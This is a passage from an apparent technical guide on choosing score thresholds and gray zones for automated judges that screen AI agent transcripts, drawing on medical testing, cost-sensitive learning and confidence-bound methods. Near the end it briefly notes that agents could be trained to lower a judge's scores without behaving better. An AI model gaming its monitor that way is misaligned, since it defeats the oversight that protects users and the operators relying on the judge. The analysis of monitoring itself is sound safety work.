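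In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked when a doctor should order a test before deciding on treatment. Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat straight away. A test is worthwhile only in between. The reviewer in the running example corresponds to the test, the reviewer's misses to its false negatives, and blocking to treatment. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, works through the algebra for an imperfect test that costs money, and arrives at the same two formulas as above. Researchers have applied the method in the field, for example to decide for which age groups and seasons a rapid malaria test is worth doing in rural Burkina Faso, in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of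 Care Rapid Test?*

The formulas assume that a test has fixed error rates, but many medical tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring this leads doctors to test too rarely. Reviewers' error rates could similarly depend on a transcript's score. If reviewers know that a transcript scored 0.50, they may demand stronger evidence before clearing it and so miss fewer violations, in which case the upper boundary should be higher than 0.288. But they may also find these cases harder, which would lower the boundary, so the company needs to measure their error rates at different scores.

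The central point of *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is that when the errors of an automatic decision have unequal costs, it can be right to act against the more likely label. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, just as the system in the example blocks transcripts that score 0.30. Elkan's formula for the cut-off between two actions reduces to *F*/(*F* + *M*) when correct decisions cost nothing.

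Elkan also noted that costs can differ between items. For example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. The boundaries can vary with these costs. Suppose some agents in the running example can delete customer data, and a miss involving one of them costs 5,000. With the imperfect reviewers, the boundaries for those agents would be about 0.002 and 0.04. Nearly every transcript that passes now would be close to needing a review, and the system would block the whole group at 0.10.

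The formulas also work only if *p* is the true probability in the company's own traffic. A judge that is well calibrated on a test set made up half of violations will greatly overstate the risk where only 2% of items are violations. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the odds of a violation by the real base-rate odds divided by the test set's. In this example, it turns a score of 0.90 into a probability of about 0.16. The correction assumes that violations and harmless items each look the same in real traffic as in the test set.

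### Pricing errors in content moderation

Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work for the Los Angeles company Zefr, put prices on these errors and on human review. They priced a review at the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly wage, and an undetected error at the value of the business the company expected to lose when dissatisfied customers left. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. The price of an error reflects the company's losses, not the harm to anyone who sees a violent video, which could be much larger.

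Bachar and colleagues then trained a small model to predict whether a language model's verdict was correct, using the label probabilities, the stated confidence and the two codes for inconclusive evidence and an inconclusive definition. On 1,680 texts, the small model ranked errors better than any single probability measure for all seven language models, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.89, and it beat the best single measure for only three of nine models.

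The codes helped predict errors as well as route items. Removing them clearly raised costs for two of the Gemini models, even though they appeared on fewer than 5% of items. They also help with pricing, because a review is worth less when the definition is the problem and reviewers are likely to disagree.

The headline result was a drop in the reported cost for GPT-4o mini on the texts, from 132 dollars with the best single measure to 38 dollars. Never escalating cost 127 dollars. These figures can't be right as total costs. The test set contained 150 errors, so each error cost about 85 cents and each review about 54 cents. At that rate, reviewing the 148 items the system escalated would alone have cost about 80 dollars, more than the 38 dollars reported.

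The problem is that the cost formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds the full cost of an error when the system misses one and also subtracts that cost when a reviewer catches one. Elkan had warned against this kind of mistake, where some costs are measured from one baseline and some from another. His example was a well-known loan dataset in which refusing a good customer cost 1 and refusing a bad one cost 0, although the bank's cash position is the same after any refusal.

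The mistake halves the threshold. With errors counted once, a review priced at 0.64 of an error is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, but the published formula sets the threshold at 32%. On a yes-or-no question, a verdict that is more likely wrong than right should simply be reversed, so no review would be worthwhile at these prices.

Recalculated from the published totals with each error counted once, the cost of the GPT-4o mini system was about 123 dollars, barely less than the cost of never escalating. For the other six models, escalation cost about the same as never escalating or more, up to about 164 dollars. The system did better against other confidence measures, the best of which would have cost about 220 dollars for GPT-4o mini. A threshold chosen with the right formula would have sent fewer items to review. The study is therefore good evidence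 that combining signals helps find errors in text, but not that escalation saved money at these prices.

The researchers also recalculated the costs at other price ratios, but those results are inconsistent. With the threshold held fixed, more expensive reviews can only raise the total cost. Yet for GPT-4o mini on the texts, the reported total falls from 78 to 38 as the ratio increases from 0.4 to 0.64, then rises to 178 at 0.9.

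### When nobody knows what an error costs

One objection is that nobody can say what a missed violation costs. How serious this is depends partly on how far the boundaries move when the estimate is wrong. The next table shows the running example with the cost of a miss halved and doubled.

| Price of a miss | Boundaries, perfect reviewers | Reviews a day | Boundaries, imperfect reviewers | Reviews a day |
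|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.020 and 0.90 | 600 or 1,500 (a tie) | 0.037 and 0.436 | 450 |
| 500 | 0.010 and 0.90 | 1,500 | 0.019 and 0.288 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 and 0.90 | 1,500 | 0.009 and 0.172 | 1,200 |

The lower boundary moves roughly in inverse proportion to the price of a missed violation. If reviewers are perfect, the upper boundary doesn't depend on that price, because neither blocking nor review lets a violation through. If reviewers make mistakes, both boundaries depend on it.

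A rough estimate of the price can be good enough. Suppose the company uses a price of 500 and has imperfect reviewers. If the true price is 1,000, it loses nothing, because the best decision for each group is the same at both prices. If the true price is 250, it pays about 23,800 a day instead of 18,700, mostly for reviews of low-risk transcripts. These results are more abrupt than they would be with real scores, because the six groups are coarse. Tenfold errors are more serious. When Yu and colleagues raised the price of a miss from 1 to 500, the escalation rate rose from 1.7% to 44%, where it levelled off.

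Asking experts to name a threshold directly doesn't avoid the problem. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at around 2 to 3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20 to 50%. A threshold of 2% implies that failing to treat a sick patient is 49 times as bad as treating a healthy one, while a threshold of 25% implies that it is three times as bad.

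The doctors' estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when people combine them. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. In one study in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% participants named. A company should therefore ask its experts for both prices and thresholds, and discuss any large gap between them.

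Another option is to set a tolerated error rate and derive the boundaries from it, which is attractive when errors and reviews are hard to express in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that setting a price for rejection, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage leads to the same form of rule: accept the decisions with the lowest expected loss and reject the rest. Only the way of finding the threshold differs, so a tolerated error rate always implies a price.

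Suppose the company in the example decides that at most 10% of violations, or 20 a day, may get through. With its imperfect reviewers, the cheapest gray zone lets about 27 through. Blocking the 300 transcripts at 0.10 instead of reviewing them would prevent six of those misses, but it would also block about 257 more harmless transcripts. Each miss avoided would cost nearly 1,900, almost four times the price the company set for a miss, and the number of misses would still be slightly above the limit of 20. The company may decide that this is worth it, but it should know the cost per miss before deciding.

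The same calculation can test boundaries already in use. With perfect reviewers, the illustrative gray zone from 0.05 to 0.70 makes sense only if a miss costs between 50 and 250 and a false alarm between 10 and 25. If the people responsible find those ranges absurd, the boundaries are wrong.

A fixed limit is still reasonable when a law or contract sets one, or when some errors are unacceptable at almost any price. Lonkar recommends a separate limit for each critical kind of error, so that good results on one can't offset bad results on another. If no threshold meets every limit, the system shouldn't decide cases alone. Strict limits also take a lot of data to verify. An evaluator needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 1,000. The judge in the running example couldn't meet that limit on the transcripts it passes,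 because even its lowest-scoring group contains two violations per 1,000.

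## How medical tests draw an indeterminate range

Many medical tests have two cut-offs even though nobody has quantified the harm their errors cause. Patients who score below the lower cut-off probably don't have the disease, those who score above the upper cut-off probably do, and results in between are indeterminate. Researchers have published three main procedures for finding the cut-offs. The first starts from how reliable each result must be, the second from the test's error rates, and the third from the scores that are least informative to a doctor.

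Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. For an automated judge, sensitivity is the share of violations it catches, and specificity is the share of harmless items it passes.

### Requiring a level of certainty

In *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests* (2003), Coste and Pouchot first ask how likely the doctor needs the disease to be after a positive result, and how unlikely after a negative one. Their method combines these requirements with the probability of disease before the test, which is often the prevalence among similar patients.

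A test result's likelihood ratio is how many times more common that result is among people with the disease than among people without it. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

In *Measurement of Uncertainty in Prediction of No-Reflow Phenomenon*, Ozturk, Esenboga and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 510 people treated for a heart attack. Doctors had reopened the blocked artery, but in 110 patients blood still didn't flow through it normally, a complication called no-reflow. The researchers tried to predict no-reflow from an index based on blood cell counts.

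1. The probability of no-reflow before the test was 110/510, or 0.216. The odds were 110 to 400, or 0.275.
2. The researchers wanted at least 60% of positive results to be right, which means odds of 1.5. A positive result therefore needed a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5/0.275, or about 5.45.
3. They wanted at least 95% of negative results to be right, which leaves odds of no-reflow of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. A negative result therefore needed a likelihood ratio of at most 0.053/0.275, or about 0.19.
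4. The index values that met these requirements were 612 for the lower cut-off and 1,791 for the upper one.

The range between the two cut-offs contained 220 patients, or 43%. According to the published totals, no-reflow occurred in 9 of the 183 patients below the range (5%) and 65 of the 107 above it (61%). The method met the researchers' criteria, at least on the data they used to choose the cut-offs.

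Strict accuracy requirements can leave few patients with a definite result. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) describes a blood test for iron deficiency in 210 children. Coste and Pouchot had required that at most one in 1,000 children with a negative result be deficient, and that 70% of positive results be right. The test couldn't classify 88% of the children to those standards.

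The requirements also apply to the average of everyone beyond a cut-off, so results close to it can be much less certain. *Clinical validation of a plasma-based antibody-free LC–MS method* evaluates a blood test that gives each patient a probability of having amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers wanted 87.5% of positive results and 87.5% of negative results to be right, which put the cut-offs at 0.30 and 0.67. If the probabilities are accurate, a patient just below 0.30 has almost a 30% chance of having plaques, although only 12.5% of all patients with a negative result have them.

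The same thing can happen with a judge. Suppose the company in the running example requires 99.5% of passed transcripts to be harmless and 70% of blocked transcripts to be violations. This gives the illustrative gray zone from 0.05 to 0.70. Violations make up only 0.37% of everything that passes, because 8,500 safer transcripts bring the average down. But they make up 2% of the 900 transcripts scored at 0.02, which were worth reviewing at the example's prices. A company that uses this method should therefore also check the riskiest group it lets through.

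### Fixing sensitivity and specificity

Greiner and colleagues introduced a simpler procedure in 1995 that sets a standard for sensitivity and specificity, usually 90% or 95%. With a standard of 95%, 5% of people with the disease score below the lower cut-off, and 5% of people without it score above the upper one. The procedure doesn't need an estimate of prevalence, but without one, users can't tell how reliable a result will be.

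*Availability and threshold of the vasoactive-inotropic score for predicting early extubation* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports an indeterminate range for a score that adds up the doses of drugs supporting the heart and blood pressure. The study used the score to predict which of 379 patients would still need a breathing tube eight hours after heart valve surgery. With both error rates set at 5%, the indeterminate range ran from 12 to 17.2 and included 49.3% of patients. The error rates published for each score can be used to work out what happened to patients below, within and above that range.

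| Score | Patients | Still needed the tube after eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | 27 | 12 (44%) |
| 12 to 17.2 | 187 | 93 (50%) |
| Above 17.2 | 165 | 162 (98%) |
| All | 379 | 267 (70%) |

High scores were very reliable, but low ones were hardly more reliable than indeterminate ones. The lower cut-off met its standard, since only 12 of the 267 patients who needed the tube for longer scored below it. But few of the other patients did either, so those 12 made up nearly half of all the patients below the cut-off.

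At low prevalence, the problem is worse at the upper cut-off. In the running example, a 95% standard would let the system block up to 490 of the day's 9,800 harmless transcripts. The system would block everything scored at 0.10 or more, which is 600 transcripts, 435 of them harmless. The standard would also allow at most 10 violations to pass, but the lowest-scoring group already contains 17, so nothing could pass and the remaining 9,400 transcripts would all go to reviewers.

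The stated rates also don't hold among the people who get an answer. Landsheer (2016), in *Interval of Uncertainty*, tested the procedure on 380 men with prostate cancer, predicting whether the cancer had grown through the capsule around the prostate. With a 95% standard, sensitivity and specificity were only about 89% among the men who got an answer, meaning those outside the indeterminate range. The standard allows errors for 5% of all the men in each group, those with and without such growth, but the errors all occur among the smaller number who get an answer.

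### Marking the scores that tell the doctor least

Landsheer proposed finding the uninformative scores directly, by plotting the scores of people with and without the disease as two curves of equal area. Where the curves cross, a score is equally common in both groups. The likelihood ratio there is 1, so the result does not change the probability of disease.

The "uncertain interval" extends in both directions from that point as long as the scores inside it barely separate the two groups. By default, sensitivity and specificity within the interval cannot exceed 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

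When Ozturk and colleagues applied this method to their heart attack patients, the interval contained only 40 people. Nine of them (22.5%) had no-reflow, close to the 21.6% rate in the whole group, so doctors learned nothing new about these patients from the index.

A doctor may still be able to decide when a result falls near the crossing point. Landsheer compares a decision there to flipping a coin, but this is true only if half the patients have the disease. A doctor who predicted normal flow for all 40 patients would have been right about 31 of them.

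The distinction matters a lot for a judge that screens for rare violations. If its scores are calibrated, the curves cross where the score equals the prevalence, which is 0.02 in the running example. The 900 transcripts at that score contain 9% of the violations and 9% of the harmless transcripts. An uncertain interval around 0.02 would send these transcripts to reviewers and block everything that scores higher, including the 300 transcripts at 0.10, of which 270 are harmless. A cut-off of 0.02 between passing and blocking makes sense only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, but the example assumes it is 10 times as bad.

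Of the three procedures, Coste and Pouchot's is the best starting point for a screening judge because it takes prevalence into account. The uncertain interval is more useful for finding where the judge's score adds no information. It could also suit comparisons of two answers, where each is about equally likely to be better and the two errors are equally bad.

### How wide the range should be

The procedures place very different shares of people in the indeterminate range, even when applied to the same data. The table combines results from Landsheer's two papers and from Ozturk and colleagues.

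| Data | Required certainty | Fixed sensitivity and specificity | Uncertain interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron deficiency, 210 children | 88% | 72% (95% standard) | 39% |
| Carriers of muscular dystrophy, 209 women | 42% | 53% (95% standard) | 20% |
| Spread of prostate cancer, 380 men | not tested | 32% (90% standard) or 53% (95%) | 38% |
| No-reflow, 510 patients | 43% | not tested | 8% |

The uncertain interval is usually the narrowest range, but on the prostate data it was wider than the range for a 90% standard. Somebody has to choose a setting for each procedure, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of procedure.

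A wider indeterminate range generally makes the remaining results more accurate, but fewer people get a result. On the muscular dystrophy data, Landsheer estimated an accuracy of 89% outside each of the two wider ranges and 85% outside the uncertain interval. But the uncertain interval gave 68% of all the women a correct result, compared with 51% and 42% for the wider ranges. A single cut-off gave 83% a correct result. An indeterminate range is therefore an improvement only if the next step for the people in it works better than classifying them by a single cut-off.

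Recent blood tests for Alzheimer's disease measure p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that rises in the blood of people with the disease. *Clinical performance of the fully automated Lumipulse plasma p‐tau217 assay* compared three standards in a study of 148 people. A stricter standard puts more patients in the intermediate range, and those patients would need a lumbar puncture, which takes a sample of spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back.

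| Sensitivity and specificity | People in the intermediate range | Errors outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 (16.9%) | 15 |
| 95% | 45 (30.4%) | 8 |
| 97.5% | 63 (42.6%) | 5 |

Raising the standard from 90% to 95% would mean 20 more lumbar punctures and 7 fewer errors, or about three punctures for each error avoided. The next step would take six. These numbers are small, but the calculation is a good way to choose between standards because it weighs the extra punctures against the errors avoided. The last step can also greatly enlarge the intermediate group. In *Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217*, going from 95% to 97.5% increased that group from 27% of patients to about 61%.

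### When the same cut-offs meet a different population

Cut-offs that work in one hospital may not work in another where the disease is more or less common. *The utility of B-type natriuretic peptide in the diagnosis of heart failure* reviews a blood test that emergency departments use for patients who may have heart failure. The review gives the probability of heart failure after a result below 105 or above 300 picograms per millilitre.

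| Probability before the test | After a low result | After a high result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 46% |
| 50% | 12% | 88% |
| 90% | 56% | 99% |

A low result practically rules out heart failure in a patient who was unlikely to have it, but if the patient had a 90% chance beforehand, heart failure is still more likely than not.

Palmqvist, Warmenhoven and colleagues found a milder version of this in *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care* (2025). They chose two p-tau217 cut-offs at a clinic in Malmö, using a 95% standard, and applied them unchanged to four other groups in Sweden, Spain and Italy. The study covered 1,767 people. Between 12% and 17% of each group fell in the intermediate range, and the test was right for 92 to 94% of the others. But in Brescia, where 71% of the patients had Alzheimer's pathology, only 84% of negative results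 were right, compared with at least 90% everywhere else.

Choosing new cut-offs for each group doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay* applied the same 95% standard to two groups of patients in China and found cut-offs of 1.54 and 3.94 in one group and 2.77 and 4.66 in the other. A reading of 2 would be indeterminate by the first pair and negative by the second.

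The size of the indeterminate group can reveal that a population is different. *Age‐related increase in plasma p‐tau217 in amyloid‐beta–negative cognitively unimpaired individuals* (Mammel, Gonzalez‐Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) measured p-tau217 in 360 older people who had normal cognition and no sign of amyloid on a brain scan. The indeterminate range contained 6.1% of those under 70 but 32.5% of those over 80. Positive results, all of them false, rose only from 0.9% to 5%. The oldest group had only 40 people, but the indeterminate range seems to have caught most of the additional results that would otherwise have been false positives.

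A company should track its judge's escalation rate separately for each type of item. If the rate jumps for one type of agent, the judge's scores may have drifted for reasons unrelated to violations. The company should also state the prevalence range in which its boundaries are valid, as *Antibodies in the Diagnosis of Coeliac Disease* does for a blood test in children. One version of that test is reliable when 8.6% to 64.3% of the children tested have the disease.

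### Repeating the test or using another one

Whether repeating a test helps after an unclear result depends on why the result was unclear. Coste and Pouchot show that the width of the indeterminate range depends partly on measurement error and partly on real biological variation. Repeating the test can average out the measurement error, but it can't distinguish healthy people from sick people who have the same levels of what the test measures.

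There is little direct evidence on repeat tests. In *Performance of a molecular assay to detect Mycobacterium tuberculosis complex DNA*, Verza, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested 302 sputum samples in Brazil, and three gave borderline results. The laboratories repeated those three tests, and all were still inconclusive. Three samples are far too few to estimate how often repeat tests remain inconclusive.

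A repeat test can also give a clear result that isn't informative. Landsheer points out that readings always vary a little, so a patient near a single cut-off may test positive one day and negative the next. Accepting the second reading because it falls on one side would leave the result to chance.

An automated judge may not even vary in this way, since JEV gave identical verdicts on repeated requests. An operator who wants to know more about an uncertain transcript needs new evidence or a different kind of check.

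Doctors usually arrange a second test for patients whose first result is indeterminate. According to *Plasma p-tau217, quantified by the fully automated LUMIPULSE G platform, outperforms p-tau181*, p-tau217 tests typically leave 12 to 30% of patients in the intermediate range, and those patients then have a spinal fluid test or a brain scan. Children with an indeterminate coeliac blood test have a biopsy. In both cases, the second test looks for more direct signs of the disease.

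Adding a second marker to the original test can also produce fewer unclear results. When Palmqvist and colleagues divided p-tau217 by the level of another protein, the intermediate group shrank from 15–16% of patients to 7–10%. But in primary care, results outside the intermediate range became significantly less accurate, so a smaller range doesn't necessarily mean a better test.

A third category is also pointless if it doesn't lead to a different action. Lucid Diagnostics sells a test for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In *Analytical Validation of a DNA Methylation Biomarker Test* (2024), Ghosal, Verma and colleagues at the company looked at samples close to the cut-offs. Only 57% of the results matched the endoscopy findings, while 40% were false positives and 3% false negatives. The company still decided against reporting an "indeterminate" result, partly because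 doctors couldn't act on it.

The company has a commercial interest in clear answers, but the argument is reasonable here because every positive result already leads to an endoscopy. An automated judge that worked the same way would send every flagged item to a reviewer and never block anything by itself, so it would need only a lower boundary.

### What an indeterminate result reveals

An indeterminate result can change the probability of disease considerably. In the coeliac study, 34% of the children without a known antibody deficiency had the disease. Among the 49 whose blood test was indeterminate, the published counts imply that 32 (65%) did. In the heart surgery study, an indeterminate result lowered the chance of needing the tube for longer from 70% to 50%.

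Treating an unclear result as negative while the patient waits is risky. Januzzi and colleagues (2006) studied 1,256 people who came to hospital with acute shortness of breath. A blood test for heart failure was indeterminate for 215 of them, and 116 of those (54%) had heart failure. A company that lets uncertain transcripts pass until a reviewer is free should likewise find out how many of them contain violations.

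Studies often leave indeterminate results out of their statistics. Verza and colleagues removed their three borderline samples from the analysis, which made little difference because there were so few. But Landsheer cites a review of 120 studies of a heart scan, of which 109 had some results that doctors couldn't evaluate. Only 26 of the studies reported enough to show how many patients with and without the disease had such results. In the BMJ, Shinkins and colleagues also found that accuracy studies don't report inconclusive results consistently.

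Leaving out intermediate results can make a test look much more accurate. For primary care patients, Palmqvist and colleagues reported an accuracy of 92% with two cut-offs, compared with 85% with one. But 16% of patients were in the intermediate range, so the blood test alone correctly classified only about 77% of all patients. Both figures are useful, and Palmqvist and colleagues clearly state the intermediate share. Anyone who reports the accuracy of a judge with a gray zone should also report the share of items that fall in it and how many of those escalated items were violations.

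In medicine, a biopsy or scan can often show later whether a test result was right, though not always clearly. *Blood-based biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, a position paper by Italian medical societies, notes that studies use different thresholds for a positive amyloid brain scan, from 13.5 to 24 on the same scale, so some people are positive in one study and negative in another. When an automated judge decides whether a transcript misled a user, there may be no better test, and the decision can then only be checked against another person's opinion.

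Another difference is that people and models can adapt to a judge's boundaries, while a patient's blood doesn't change when a laboratory moves its cut-off. People who want their posts to stay online can learn what a judge lets through, and developers can train AI agents in ways that lower the agents' scores without making them behave better. Medical cut-offs need checking when the patients change, but a judge's boundaries may need checking because of changes the boundaries themselves have caused.

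## Choosing thresholds on a labelled sample

A cost calculation or an accuracy standard leads to a rule such as "accept the judge's verdicts as long as no more than 10% of them are wrong". Someone then has to use a sample of items with trusted verdicts to find a score threshold that satisfies the rule. The loosest threshold that meets the limit on the sample breaks it on new data about half the time.

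Suppose the judge's true error rate is 12% on the verdicts it accepts at some threshold. If the sample contains 50 such verdicts, there is a 44% chance that five or fewer are wrong, which would make the threshold appear to meet the 10% limit. Searching through many thresholds makes this problem worse, because the search tends to select those where the sample happens to contain few errors. A larger sample reduces how far the true error rate is likely to exceed the limit. But the observed error rate at the chosen threshold still only just meets the limit, so the true rate is about as likely to be above it as below.

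### Loosening the threshold step by step

Jung and colleagues replace the observed error rate with an upper confidence bound, because a sample may happen to contain few errors. If *k* of *n* accepted verdicts are wrong, the bound is the highest true error rate at which a sample of that size would contain *k* or fewer errors with probability at least *δ*. With *δ* = 10%, the true rate exceeds the bound in at most 10% of samples. The spreadsheet formula for the bound is BETA.INV(1 − *δ*, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

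The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the tolerated error, *δ* and a list of thresholds from strictest to loosest, before looking at the labels.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted verdicts and the wrong ones, and compute the bound.
3. If the bound is within the tolerated error, move to the next threshold and repeat.
4. Stop at the first threshold where the bound is too high, and use the one before it.

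Here is a fictional example with 500 labelled comparisons of two answers, a tolerated error of 10% and *δ* = 10%.

| Accept verdicts with confidence of at least | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.95 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 20 | 7.7% | 10.3% |
| 0.80 | 320 | 30 | 9.4% | 11.8% |
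| 0.75 | 380 | 42 | 11.1% | 13.4% |

As the operator lowers the threshold, the bound first exceeds 10% at 0.85, so the operator uses 0.90 and the judge decides 40% of the comparisons. Based on the observed error alone, the operator would have chosen 0.80, and the judge would have decided 64%.

Testing several thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this, because the procedure can end at a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes. The chance of that is at most 10%, however long the list is.

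The list shouldn't start with too strict a threshold, though. With these settings, a threshold that accepts fewer than 22 sample items fails even if every verdict is right. If that threshold came first, the procedure would stop there with nothing accepted.

### Simulated Annotators

The procedure works with any confidence score, but with a poor one the judge can decide few cases. Jung and colleagues therefore designed their own score, Simulated Annotators. The judge sees a few comparisons with one person's choices, then predicts that person's choice on the new item. It does this for, say, five people with five examples each. The system averages the five sets of probabilities and takes the higher average as its confidence. If the verdict changes with the examples, the confidence is low.

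On a benchmark of chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72, compared with the plain label probability. It isn't clear that the gain comes from imitating people. With random labels on the examples, the calibration error was 0.113 and the AUROC 0.71, so most of the gain on that benchmark seems to come from averaging over varied prompts. On a benchmark of summaries, though, random labels gave almost none of the improvement in AUROC.

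The method can also be expensive. With five simulated people, a cascade ending in GPT-4 cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. With one simulated person, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as that baseline, and coverage fell only from 63% to 61%.

### How the bound performed

The main test used summaries of online posts. The target was 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators, and *δ* was 10%. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time setting the threshold on a new sample of 500 labelled items and checking it on the rest. The cascade started with Mistral 7B and passed uncertain cases to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. All three models are now old, so the results mainly show how the methods compare.

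| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold of 0.9, as if perfectly calibrated | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 with the loosest threshold that met the target on the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the confidence bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

As the theory predicts, the bounded cascade missed its target in about one run in ten, which *δ* allows. On a set of chatbot conversations with a target of 85%, it met the target in 91.0% of runs, against 54.4% for GPT-4 with a threshold chosen on observed error. Coverage is harder to compare, because the bounded method used three judges and the others only one. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit with JEV, where a cautious bound and about 100 labels cut the risk of a bad threshold from about 45% to 5%.

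### How many labels it takes

Strict limits need much larger samples. If the true residual error is 1%, the chance that *n* accepted verdicts are all right is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. A company therefore needs 299 accepted verdicts with no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that residual error is below 1%. Each error in the sample raises the number of verdicts needed.

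| Errors in the sample | To show error below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

These figures count only accepted verdicts, so people have to label more items to reach them. If the judge accepts 40% of cases, getting 299 accepted verdicts requires about 750 labels.

Even a judge that meets the limit can easily fail the test. A judge with a true residual error of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 verdicts. With 2,000 accepted verdicts, the test allows 12 errors, and the same judge passes about 79% of the time. A company that expects its judge to be only a little better than the limit should plan for thousands of labels or accept a looser limit.

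The team also shouldn't reuse a sample after a failure. If it rewrites the prompt until the bound looks good on the same sample, the result may again be due to chance, so the final version needs fresh labels.

### What the 2026 methods add

In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues use a more permissive rule. It accepts the loosest threshold at which

(errors + 1) / accepted verdicts ≤ tolerated error.

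In the example above, the threshold of 0.80 passes because 31/320 is 9.7%, and coverage is 64% instead of 40%. But the guarantee is weaker, because the rule aims to keep the error within the limit on average over many labelled samples, and a threshold chosen from any one sample can still give an error above the limit. In tests of SCOPE on an open model trained as a judge, the error on one benchmark averaged 9.8% over 1,000 runs, against a limit of 10%. The standard deviation was 2.3 points, so an error of 12% would not have been unusual.

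The average stayed within the limit in all the main experiments. That is better evidence than the published proof, which assumes that a new item is still interchangeable with the sample items after they have been used to choose the threshold. This assumption doesn't hold in general, because a threshold tends to look better on the data used to choose it.

SCOPE also accepted more verdicts than Jung and colleagues' method in a direct comparison, 25 to 54% against 17 to 23%. However, the comparison favours SCOPE because it counted the simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities, which left only three possible confidence levels and so very few thresholds to choose from. SCOPE could suit an organisation that sets many thresholds and cares about their average, but a company that will run one threshold for months should prefer the stricter bound.

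*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* sets two thresholds, one for accepting a verdict straight away and one for accepting it after a web search. Badshah and colleagues compute the same kind of upper bound as Jung and colleagues, but try every pair of thresholds and keep the one with the highest coverage. The bound holds for a pair chosen in advance, so this search weakens it. When they corrected for every pair they tried, with a tolerated error of 20%, coverage fell from 82% to 5% on one set of questions and from 74% to 30% on another.

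The correction is far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same items, and the average error stayed within the limit without it. A simple alternative is to split the labelled sample, choose the pair on one half and compute the bound on the other. This requires more labels but no correction.

In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on picking the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. Their system first makes a shortlist, using labelled data to find how far down the judge's ranking the list must go so that it includes the answer people prefer in at least 90% of cases. It then picks one answer from the shortlist if the judge's lead for that answer exceeds a threshold set by the step-by-step procedure, and otherwise abstains. With ten candidates and a target of 81% agreement, this method met the target in 90 to 97% of runs,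 compared with 48 to 79% for going straight to one answer.

The researchers attribute the low success rates to the judge having to spread its probability over all the candidates, so that high confidence no longer goes with high agreement. This is probably only part of the explanation. A poor confidence score should make the step-by-step procedure stop early and accept little, but it shouldn't cause the procedure to break its limit. The low success rates may therefore be partly due to how the researchers set up the one-stage version. The combined guarantee for the shortlist method also assumes that the preferred answer is at least as likely to be on the shortlist when the judge is confident. Their data support this assumption, but a new user would have to check it.

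Another approach is to improve the confidence score itself. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate estimator to rank verdicts that people agree with above those they disagree with, and reports that thresholds then meet their agreement targets more often.

### What a bound leaves out

All of these methods measure agreement with the labels. If the labellers share a blind spot with the judge, the mistakes they have in common count as correct verdicts in the bound. The way answers are labelled can also change how many cases the judge may decide. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, one judge could decide 56% of a set of questions at a tolerated error of 15% when another language model determined whether each answer matched the reference. When the researchers required an exact match in wording instead, the judge could decide none.

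Random mistakes in the labels are safer but reduce coverage, because most of them look like errors by the judge. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in SCOPE's sample, the true error rate among accepted verdicts fell to about half the limit, but coverage for Llama 3.1 70B on one benchmark fell from 55% to 15%. Rechecking a few hundred labels may therefore be more useful than collecting a few hundred new ones.

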